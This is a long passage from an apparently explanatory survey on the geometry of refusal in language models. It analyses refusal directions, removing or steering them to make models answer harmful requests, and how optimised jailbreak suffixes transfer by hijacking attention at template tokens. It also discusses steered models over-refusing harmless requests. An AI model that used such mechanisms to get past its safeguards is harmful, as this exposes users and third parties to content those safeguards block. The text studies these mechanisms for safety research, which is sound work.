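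Correcting for the spread would still not give a normal in the sense used for images. The formula finds the best boundary between two sets of prompts, whereas the normals for photographs came from the network's own scores. For example, the two-pixel camera's boundary has the normal (3, 4) whatever pictures it takes. If the average day picture is (8, 5) and the average night picture is (2, 5), the mean difference is (6, 0), which is 53 degrees from that normal.

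Yet (6, 0) would pass the causal test. Adding it to the average night picture gives (8, 5), which the camera labels "day". A long enough step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the normal crosses a flat boundary. Since (6, 0) is 53 degrees from the normal, it has to be 5/3 as long as the shortest step that crosses, and it is easily long enough. The fact that adding r to harmless prompts causes refusal therefore shows that r has a sizeable component along the normals near those prompts, but it only loosely limits the angle between r and those normals.

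The angle also matters for measuring attacks. If the true normal is 31 degrees from r, up to half the length of the part of a suffix's shift that is orthogonal to r could be movement towards the boundary.

### The missing singular-value test

A difference in means is always one vector, however much the individual prompts differ in direction. Suppose half of the harmful prompts are displaced from the harmless mean by (1, 5) and the other half by (1, −5). The mean difference is then (1, 0), which is 79 degrees from both displacements. Calculating r therefore doesn't show that a single direction describes a model's prompts.

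The causal tests provide stronger evidence. When adding one vector makes a model refuse many different harmless requests, the decision boundary's normals near those requests must have some component in common. But like fooling rates for images, this result doesn't show how many directions the normals share.

The singular-value test from vision should also be possible for refusal. For each of a few hundred prompts, researchers could take the activation at a fixed layer and template token and find the nearest point where F = 0. The gradient of F there is the normal. The rest of the test would be the same as for photographs. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this, although some have examined related gradients.

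*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) comes closest. It studies OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. For each of 60 harmful prompts, Labunets took one tiny training step towards a refusal and recorded how the activation at the start of the reply moved. The matrix of these movements had a *stable rank* of about 1 to 3. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Here it would be 1 if all the movements lay along one line and 60, the maximum, if they were spread evenly. Averaged over seven sets of prompts, the leading axis had a cosine of 0.96 with the mean movement and 0.56 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in this model's activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

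That is good evidence that training on different harmful prompts pushes activations in similar directions. A cosine of 0.56 is an angle of 56 degrees, though, so the shared axis and the refusal direction are related but far from identical. The movements are also not normals to the boundary, because they depend on how the training step changes the weights, and Labunets measured them where the prompts lay rather than at the boundary.

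The gradients also agree partly because refusals use stock wording. At the last layer, the gradient for a target token contains the vector that the model uses to score that token. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same vector, whatever the prompt. Labunets tested this by pairing 80 fixed prompts with refusals that began in up to 16 different ways. The stable rank of the gradients rose overall at every layer examined, meaning that the gradients agreed less when the wording varied. The gradients of F would have the same problem, since F depends on only one or two opening tokens.

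Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, included a control for wording. They computed gradients for 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals on Llama-2 7B, then repeated the calculation for harmless prompts paired with the same refusals and for harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. The table gives the share of the total squared singular values, in per cent, that belonged to the ten largest:

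| Prompts and replies | All gradients | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with refusals | 78 | 59 |
| Harmless, with the same refusals | 57 | 32 |
| Harmless, with helpful answers | 29 | 24 |

For 200 random vectors in a space with very many dimensions, the share would be about 5 per cent. Giving harmless prompts refusals instead of helpful answers nearly doubles the share, so stock wording evidently accounts for much of the concentration. Harmful prompts add to the concentration beyond the effect of wording, even after the mean is removed. Some of that addition may be an artefact, because Chen and colleagues shuffled the refusals among the harmless prompts, so those replies didn't fit their prompts as the originals did.

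These gradients are also taken with respect to the model's weights, not its activations, so they show how training would change the model. A normal shows how a prompt's activation would have to move to cross the boundary. The same limit applies to *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which finds similarly concentrated weight gradients in several models. It also finds that the gradient from a single refusal example spans nearly the same directions as the gradients from a whole batch.

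Both kinds of gradient make it likely that the singular values of the true normals would fall quickly, as they did for CaffeNet, but not that a single direction would be enough. On Llama-2 7B, the ten leading directions account for only 78 per cent of the total, and other experiments have found several separate directions that each affect refusal.

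## Whether refusal has one direction, several or a curved boundary

The mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts is always a single vector, so it cannot show whether other vectors also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such vectors directly and found many. Other researchers have since reported different directions for different kinds of refusal, a separate direction for harmfulness, and signs of nonlinearity. Several of these findings would appear even if refusal had a single flat boundary, although they seem to count against one.

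### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to search for a vector with two properties. Adding more of it to the model's activations should make refusal steadily more likely. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests but leave its replies to harmless ones unchanged. They ran the search on seven open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

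The resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the mean difference, or better, and had fewer side effects. Removing the new vector lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a truthfulness test by 4.4 points, compared with 8.3 for the mean difference. The mean difference evidently contains parts that are mostly unrelated to refusal, as expected if it is not quite the normal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such vectors. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N. The *cone* they span contains every combination

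λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Every direction in a *refusal cone* should have both properties. To check this, they drew 256 directions from each cone. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as N grew. Larger Qwen models coped better with the extra dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

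A five-dimensional cone is compatible with a single flat boundary, as the two-pixel camera shows. The camera's score is F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 30, so brightening either pixel, or both in any proportion, moves a night picture towards "day". Setting either pixel of the day picture (8, 4) to zero turns it into a night picture. The camera therefore has a two-dimensional cone of "day" directions, but only one flat boundary with one normal. The directions in the cone need only share a positive component along that normal.

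The same reasoning works in five dimensions. If the normal leans equally towards all five basis vectors, it is 63 degrees from each. A step in any direction in the cone then crosses the boundary if it is 2.24 times as long as the shortest step that crosses it.

Unlike a cone, the subspaces in the vision theorems contain the reverse of each of their vectors. They also contain mixtures with opposite signs, such as the camera's direction (4, −3), which has no effect on F. Only 1 in 32 directions in a five-dimensional subspace lies in the cone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew random vectors from the whole span of CaffeNet's normals, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues drew only from the cone, where they already knew which sign to use.

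The subspace for CaffeNet came from the normals near individual photographs, whereas each vector in a refusal cone has to work on most prompts by itself. The cone is therefore more like the five nearly perpendicular universal perturbations of GoogLeNet. Finding the cone shows that refusal has many universal perturbations, but it doesn't measure the normals near individual prompts. If those normals did lie in a five-dimensional subspace, Theorem 1 would guarantee a universal direction that works on 80 per cent of prompts at a length of about 18 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise in Qwen2.5 14B would have to be about 72 times as long as that distance to cross the boundary.

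### Perpendicular directions can interact

Suppose r and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Removing v from an activation x leaves the component along r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

Two refusal directions can affect each other even when they are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by finding a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference and removing each of the two in turn. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

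They attribute such interactions to the network's nonlinear steps, but a linear layer can also produce them. Suppose a layer adds half of an activation's first entry to its second, turning (2, 1) into (2, 2). If someone sets the first entry to zero beforehand, the layer outputs (0, 1), so the second entry ends up as 1 instead of 2. The entries interact even though their axes are perpendicular and the layer is linear. An interaction between directions is therefore at most weak evidence of nonlinearity, and it is no evidence about the boundary's curvature.

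Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. They searched for refusal directions that were each independent of the earlier ones and of the mean difference, and found several that approximately met this requirement. Later directions worked less well, but still much better than random vectors. On Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the mean difference.

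This is good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal. But each signal need not have its own boundary, because one score can add up many signals, just as the camera's score adds up two pixels. The search was also biased towards similar directions, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them for the same target replies, which they had generated using the mean difference. They acknowledge that this may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

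A large angle between two directions does not prove that they act through separate mechanisms either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two directions that are 81 degrees apart but act through one causal channel. The paper compares refusals with wrong answers and does not study harmful requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal, one trade-off

Models also decline safe requests, for example because a question is incomplete or requires an ability they lack. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a mean difference for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, questions that treat the model as human, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

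On Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests.

A cosine of 0.5 could arise without a common refusal component, because Joad and colleagues subtracted the same harmless mean for nearly all the categories. If the harmless mean and the means of two refusal categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless mean to the two refusal means are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5.

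Steering gives better evidence of what the directions share. Joad and colleagues steered the models by adding each of the 11 directions to the activations for 100 prompts that the models should refuse and 100 that they should answer. Every direction increased refusals in both groups together. At the strengths in their main results, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the first group and 93 to 100 per cent of the second. They describe the directions as a single control knob.

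A flat boundary with normal n predicts this. Adding α·r raises every prompt's score by the same amount, α(r·n), so the prompts cross the boundary in a fixed order. A different direction changes how much steering each crossing takes, but the order stays the same, and so does the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. If the boundary were strongly curved, or if its normals varied a lot between prompts, the order in which prompts cross should depend on the direction.

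The main results are a weak test of this prediction, because any vector that makes a model refuse almost everything will produce the same two rates. The results at lower strengths are a better test, and the trade-off there was also broadly the same, although some of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually.

The directions did differ in the wording of the refusals they produced. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human produced refusals emphasizing that it was not a person, while the direction for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. The component along the boundary's normal may determine whether the model refuses, and the remaining components may shape what it writes.

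Removing a direction, unlike adding one, affects each prompt by a different amount, and the results are less clear-cut. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent for the non-safety categories. On a pooled test set, removing that direction reversed only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals, depending on the model. These results are hard to reconcile unless the pool contained few safety prompts. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87 per cent.

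Averaging explains how a mixture can do so much better. Suppose each of the 11 directions is the sum of a shared part and a private part of equal length, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and each is 45 degrees from the shared axis. Their average keeps the whole shared part, but its private part is 1/√11 as long as the shared part, so the average is about 17 degrees from the shared axis.

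Joad and colleagues found a similar structure using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break an activation down into a small number of features. A small set of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few kinds.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The previous section left open whether the refusal direction represents harm or only the act of refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) address this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

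One study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last chat-template token. At the instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests. At the template token, they lay closer to harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the instruction token thus seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the template token seem to reflect whether the model will refuse it.

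Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the template token. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two directions. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is consistent with that direction mainly triggering refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request.

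This makes the yoga reply, in which a steered Gemma called yoga dangerous, weaker evidence than it seemed. A model steered into refusing still has to produce some text, and the refusals it was trained on often cite danger.

The harmfulness direction also calls for some caution, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes a similar direction that mostly tracked the instruction's last token. The experiment with the added question is better evidence than the clusters because it tests what the direction does.

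The distinction means that a prompt can lie on the harmful side of one boundary and the compliant side of another. Translated prompts seem to do this in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026). Llama-3.1 8B complied with about 8 per cent of harmful prompts in five widely used languages, but with over 70 per cent on average in languages with less training data. For languages in the middle of that range, including Turkish and Hindi, simple classifiers could still tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the model represents the harm, but too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. However, they trained a new classifier for each language, so their result shows that the activations contain the information but doesn't show that the model uses it.

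*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a similar gap in a small Qwen model after an attacker had started its replies with compliant words. Harmful and harmless requests still produced distinguishable activations, but adding the harm direction could not restore refusal of harmful requests without also causing many harmless ones to fail. One would expect this if harmful and harmless requests are well separated along the harm direction but overlap along the normal to the refusal boundary.

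### Nonlinearity and curvature

No study published by late 2026 appears to have measured the curvature of a refusal boundary, which is how much the boundary bends as you move along it. Several studies report that refusal is nonlinear, but that doesn't show that the boundary is curved. Even with a flat boundary, a refusal score can rise in steps, level off or follow an S-shape as an activation moves perpendicular to the boundary.

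Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, make the most direct case that refusal is nonlinear. They reduced the activations of six small models to a few dimensions with one linear method (PCA) and two nonlinear ones (t-SNE and UMAP). They scored how well harmful and harmless prompts separated, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The nonlinear methods did better on every model. For Qwen2 1.5B, the best scores were −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP.

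Two groups on either side of a flat boundary could easily give the same pattern of scores, so these scores do not show that the boundary is curved. PCA keeps the directions in which the points vary most, which may not be the ones that separate the groups, and t-SNE and UMAP can make clusters look tighter than they are. The study also compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so its results concern harm at least as much as refusal.

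Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, offers causal evidence. Kim trained a nonlinear map that changes a model's activation at a single position. The map altered refusal about as effectively as fixed directions applied at many positions, while a linear map trained the same way had almost no effect. A nonlinear map can move each prompt's activation differently, which would help if the normals to the refusal boundary varied between prompts. But the linear map's failure may have more to do with the training method than with varying normals, since fixed directions found by other methods do work on these models.

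*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes a basin around each token's activation in Llama 3 8B, and often a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. This is also nonlinearity along the refusal direction rather than a sideways bend.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the boundary's curvature. It uses a matrix of second derivatives, the *steering Hessian*, to describe how sharply a loss bends as the steering vector changes. For refusal, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability of a typical refusing first token. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the loss bent 143 to 1,990 times as much along the sharpest direction as along the flattest, depending on the model and layer.

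A flat boundary can produce ratios like these. Suppose that the log-odds of refusing are a linear function of the steering vector v, with weights w, so that the boundary is exactly flat. The second derivative of −log P along a unit vector u is then

P(1 − P)(w·u)²

At the boundary, where P is ½, the loss's curvature along u is (w·u)²/4, which is positive along the normal and zero in every direction parallel to the boundary. This curvature comes from the logarithm and the conversion of scores to probabilities. Azizi and colleagues split their matrix into one part that comes from slopes, like the curvature above, and another that comes from the curvature of the model's later layers. They note that the first part typically dominates, but only the second could reveal a curved boundary.

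They also averaged over 12 prompts, which is less of a problem because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over photographs when they looked for shared curvature. But the LeNet experiment used only points on the boundary and directions parallel to it, whereas the steering Hessian is not restricted to either.

Some other studies use the same terms for different things. "Curvature" in *Curved Inference* (2025) measures how sharply an activation's path turns from layer to layer. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) includes a t-SNE plot with a curved contour between desirable and undesirable states, but the contour comes from an external model. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a decision boundary for language models' outputs in general, not for refusal specifically.

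Researchers should be able to measure the refusal boundary's curvature directly. They could again define the boundary as the set of points where the refusal score F is zero. Paiton and colleagues computed principal curvatures for images with 3,072 pixel values, and the activations in the models that Azizi and colleagues studied are similar in size, with 3,584 or 4,096 entries. Paiton and colleagues' method can also measure curvature within a chosen subspace, so researchers could compare the curvature in the span of a refusal cone with the curvature in a random subspace.

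The best clue so far is the effect of reversing a vector. The proof of Theorem 2 suggests that a vector that works because of shared curvature should work whether it is added or subtracted. Adding a refusal direction promotes refusal, while subtracting it promotes compliance, so refusal directions act like shared normals. However, researchers have mostly looked for directions that behave this way. Wollschläger and colleagues required refusal to become steadily more likely as they added more of a vector. A direction along which the boundary curved towards the prompt on both sides would have failed that requirement, so their search could not have found one.

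### Models that reason before they answer

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 14 billion parameters or fewer that reply immediately. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and its answer depends on that text as well as on the prompt. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a refusal direction still controls such a model. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and 100 harmful requests that the Llama model normally refused.

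| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Requests answered, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0 |
| Yes | Original | 39 |
| Yes | None | 70 |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94 |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48 |

Steering throughout the reply reversed almost every refusal, so this model clearly has a refusal direction. But steering had much less effect when the original chain of thought stayed in place. A chain of thought written under steering also made the model answer nearly half the requests after the steering stopped. Part of the decision must therefore be in the written reasoning, which the model can read back.

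This weakens the first premise of the geometric account, that the side of the boundary a prompt falls on predicts the reply. In a reasoning model, the hundreds of tokens generated after the prompt can move the activation across the boundary in either direction. The activation at the end of the prompt could therefore predict the reply poorly even if the boundary were perfectly flat at each token.

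Refusals are also harder to recognise in these models. Yang and colleagues checked 50 replies by hand and found that a search for stock phrases detected only 36 per cent of the refusals. Phrase-based refusal rates from older models therefore can't be compared with rates for these models.

One distilled 8-billion-parameter model is a narrow basis for conclusions about reasoning models in general. Yang and colleagues could not extend the test to proprietary models because their developers do not release the unaltered chain of thought, and outside researchers cannot access the activations that steering requires.

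## How optimised suffixes move a prompt

Steering a model along its refusal direction controls whether it refuses, but adversarial suffixes might work differently. To find out, researchers run the same request with and without a suffix and compare the activations just before the reply.

### One suffix on one model

Arditi and colleagues tried this on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 chat models, with a single adversarial suffix. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with its own random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes controlled for the effect of having more text between the request and the reply.

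At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. The similarity was high for the bare requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests that the model answered.

A lower cosine with the refusal direction doesn't by itself prove that the suffix pushed the activation away from refusal. The cosine is the activation's component along that direction divided by the activation's length. If a suffix doubled the length by moving the activation perpendicular to the refusal direction, the cosine would halve even though the component along that direction stayed the same.

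A further measurement mostly removes this doubt. Because the residual stream is a running sum, so is its component along a unit refusal direction u:

u·a = u·(embedding) + Σ u·(attention head outputs) + Σ u·(MLP outputs)

Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to this sum on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced their contributions, compared with both the random suffixes and no suffix. Each contribution is a projection onto a direction, so movement perpendicular to that direction cannot explain the drop. The heads normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mainly to the suffix.

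Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that one suffix on one small model is limited evidence. They also note a conflict with the 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*, which reported that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings may be compatible, since harmfulness and refusal seem to have separate directions. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of these prompts.

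Part of this follows from the architecture when the added text is a suffix. Appended text cannot change the request's activations, so whatever the model has computed about the request by the request's last word stays available. The suffix can change only how much of that information reaches the template tokens and the reply.

### Three measurements on 990,000 pairs

Ball and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, using four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they ran the suffix search of Zou and colleagues on 100 harmful requests, using 100 random seeds per request, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They then added each suffix to the 99 requests it was not optimised for, giving 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model.

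They described each pair with three numbers. The suffix push measures how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal, and the orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves it sideways. The third number, *refusal connectivity*, is the inner product of the refusal direction and the bare request's activation, and measures how far the request already lies in the direction of refusal. It is the margin from the earlier four-request example without the boundary's position subtracted, so it can be calculated without knowing where the boundary is.

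On every model, the three most successful suffixes strongly reduced the cosine with the refusal direction, while the three least successful hardly changed it. To measure this relationship across all the pairs, Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the *odds* that a suffix jailbreaks a request. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25.

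The regression adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds. Ball and colleagues standardised each measurement, so that one unit is one standard deviation. A coefficient β then means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β, if the other measurements stay at their averages. They fitted each measurement alone and then all three together:

| Standardised coefficient | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
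|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, jointly | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, jointly | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Refusal connectivity, jointly | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Marginal R² of the joint model | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

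(An asterisk marks a coefficient that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

On Qwen, a push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21. From the regression's constant term, the predicted chance of success is about 3 per cent for a typical request and a suffix with average measurements. It rises to 39 per cent when the push is one standard deviation above average, and to 93 per cent when it is two above. Push also helps on Llama 3.2, but the same steps raise the chance only from 0.14 to 0.4 and then to 1.2 per cent.

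Push has the largest joint coefficient on three of the models, but connectivity matters more on Vicuna. Ball and colleagues found that Vicuna's requests vary most in their connectivity, and the model answers some of them without any suffix. The 990,000 pairs include those requests, so part of Vicuna's connectivity effect probably reflects which requests it would have refused without a suffix.

Orthogonal shift seems to help predict success on its own, but much less once push is taken into account. This is probably because suffixes with a large effect on the activation tend to move it a long way in every direction, including away from refusal. With push held constant, more orthogonal shift goes with more success on two models and less on the other two. If the refusal boundary curved towards the requests, orthogonal shift should help, so these mixed results are at best weak support for curvature.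 The test is also crude, because in vision the boundary was strongly curved along only a few directions, and the total length of the shift doesn't show how much of it lay along such directions.

*Marginal R²* is the share of the variation in the log-odds that the three measurements and their products account for. It is high on three models but only 0.19 on Llama 3.2. Allowing for unexplained differences between individual requests and suffixes raises the Llama 3.2 figure to 0.66, so much of the variation on that model comes from differences that the three measurements don't capture.

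The number of pairs also makes the results look more precise than they are. Connectivity depends only on the request, so its coefficient for each model is estimated from only 100 values. The regressions also describe four individual checkpoints, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that repeating a model's pretraining with a new random seed changes which jailbreak prompts work on it.

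### Similar requests and reworded requests

If each topic had its own refusal boundary, a suffix optimised for one request should work best on similar requests. Ball and colleagues measured the similarity between the original request and the new one, using either the attacked model's activations or a separate model of sentence meaning. Suffixes transferred slightly more often between similar requests. The largest coefficient, 0.65 on Qwen, means that one standard deviation more similarity roughly doubles the odds of transfer. But similarity always explained less than 5 per cent of the variation, and on Vicuna it explained almost nothing.

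Adding similarity to the joint regression also left the push coefficients nearly unchanged. This fits the idea that refusals of different requests share much of their geometry.

These results are all correlations. The push comes before the reply, so the reply cannot have caused it, but some other effect of the suffix might produce both the push and the jailbreak. Ball and colleagues therefore reworded each request ten times and checked whether versions with lower connectivity were easier to jailbreak. They were only slightly easier. The correlation between the change in connectivity and the change in success rate was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so connectivity accounted for about 1 and 3 per cent of the variation. Rewording changes many other things about a request, which may hide a stronger effect, but a result this small adds little to the evidence from the regressions.

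They also altered the attack based on their findings. Some versions had a higher success rate on Llama 3.2 than the original, but the rate stayed below 3 per cent.

### Suffixes that crowd out the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied attention instead of directions to find out why some suffixes work on far more requests than others. For Gemma2-2B, they collected 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for one request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. They defined a suffix's *universality* as the share of these requests on which it succeeded. Most suffixes scored above 2 per cent, and the best scored between 20 and 60 per cent. Many of the 1,200 suffixes came from intermediate stages of the same 300 searches, so they are not all independent examples.

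Ben-Tov and colleagues used *attention knockout* to find which later tokens carry a suffix's effect. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. The attack almost always failed when they blocked the template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked other groups, such as the opening words of the reply.

The suffix does more than get the model to open with agreeable words, because the knockout often defeats the attack even when those words are supplied. Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to start with various neutral tokens or with an agreeable one, and the knockout still defeated nearly every attack. They then supplied a whole opening phrase that agreed to help. For most suffixes, the knockout still defeated more than 60 per cent of the attacks that had worked with this opening.

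The reverse test used 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other a suffix that failed. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, a technique called *activation patching*. In most cases the failed attack then succeeded. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate only slightly.

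For these attacks, then, the suffix's effect on the template tokens is nearly always necessary and usually sufficient for the jailbreak to succeed. Zhao and colleagues also concluded that refusal seems to form at the template tokens, because models refuse much less when those tokens are missing. This is a good reason to measure the displacement there.

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the information arriving at the last template token comes from the suffix. Let Y be the total attention output at that token in one layer, and let Y_T be the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The *dominance score* of T is

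D_T = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The groups' scores add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (4, 0) and the request contributes (0, 2), then Y is (4, 2) and ‖Y‖² is 20. The suffix scores 16/20, or 0.8, and the request scores 0.2.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared optimised suffixes with five other kinds of added text: random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, forceful but harmless demands, and handwritten jailbreaks. In the upper half of the network, the optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any of the others, and the request contributed unusually little. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after the fifteenth. They call this *hijacking*.

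More universal suffixes also tend to hijack more strongly. The rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 across 350 suffixes at the twentieth layer of Gemma2-2B, and 0.62 at the best layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B. These moderate correlations leave much of the difference between suffixes unexplained. But the relation held even when Ben-Tov and colleagues used only attacks that ended in refusal, so strong hijacking isn't just a by-product of the model complying.

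*Attention Slipping* (2025) supports the general picture. It reports that the model's attention to the harmful request falls steadily as an attack proceeds, both in suffix searches and in other kinds of jailbreak.

### Why this differs from adding a fixed vector

A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to each photograph and leaves the photograph intact, but a suffix that captures attention also reduces the request's contribution.

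In the earlier formula for one attention head, a suffix that takes a share α of the attention and contributes c changes the head's output from o to (1 − α)·o + α·c. The head's part of the push is then

α(u·o) − α(u·c)

The first term is the refusal signal that the suffix removes by crowding out the request. The second is what the suffix adds along the refusal direction. The first term grows with u·o, so the requests that trigger refusal most strongly receive the largest push.

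In this invented example, the model refuses whenever the component along u is above 3. The suffix receives three quarters of the attention and contributes nothing along u. The fixed vector subtracts 5.25 from every request's component along u, which is the average amount by which the suffix reduces it.

| Request | Component before | After the fixed vector | After the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.25 | 1 |
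| B | 6 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| C | 8 | 2.75 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 4.75 | 2.5 |

The fixed vector fails on D, while the suffix works on all four requests. Compared with the fixed vector, the suffix pushes D more and A less, since A needs only a small push.

This may explain why connectivity alone had no detectable effect on Qwen and Llama-2, but had coefficients of −1.29 and −1.38 when the regression also included push. With a fixed vector, push would be unrelated to connectivity. If suffixes crowd out the request, a request with high connectivity has to move further but also gets a larger push. These effects partly cancel, so connectivity should seem to matter little until the regression holds push constant. Plotting push against connectivity for each suffix would test this more directly, and Ball and colleagues' data should be enough to do so.

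Crowding out also changes what universality implies about the boundary. A universal image perturbation works only if the boundaries near different photographs have something in common. But if a suffix took all of the attention at the template tokens, every request would end up at the same point there. The suffix would be universal if that point lay on the compliant side, even if the boundary near each original request had a completely different orientation.

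No real suffix crowds out the request completely. The model still answers the particular request, so information about it must reach the reply, and the reply's tokens can attend to the request directly. But the more a suffix works by crowding out the request, the less we can infer about shared normals from its universality. The weak effect of semantic similarity is ambiguous for the same reason, because it could come from shared normals or from suffixes that overwrite similar and dissimilar requests alike.

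### Cause and effect

The two accounts mostly describe different stages of the same process. Any push measured at a template token has to arrive through attention. It is plausible that hijacking causes the push and that the push is why hijacking leads to compliance.

Dominance, however, measures only how much the suffix contributes, not how that contribution affects refusal. A suffix could dominate the template tokens and still promote refusal, or it could move a request with a large margin towards the boundary but leave it just short. Dominance did vary widely among failed attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how hijacking relates to the refusal directions of earlier work, but they did measure the suffix's contribution along a single fixed direction, the mean difference between successful and failed attacks. That contribution was also related to universality.

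Arditi and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the three that shows both stages in the same attention heads. As the heads' attention shifted from the request to the suffix, their contribution to refusal fell. The most direct evidence for a link between the two stages therefore still comes from one suffix.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence about what the suffix interrupts. It separates features that respond to particular kinds of harm from features that control refusal across all kinds. Suppressing the harm features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B cut the refusal features' activity at the template tokens by about half, far more than suppressing random features did. Information about harm seems to feed into refusal, as one would expect if the template tokens collect that information from the request.

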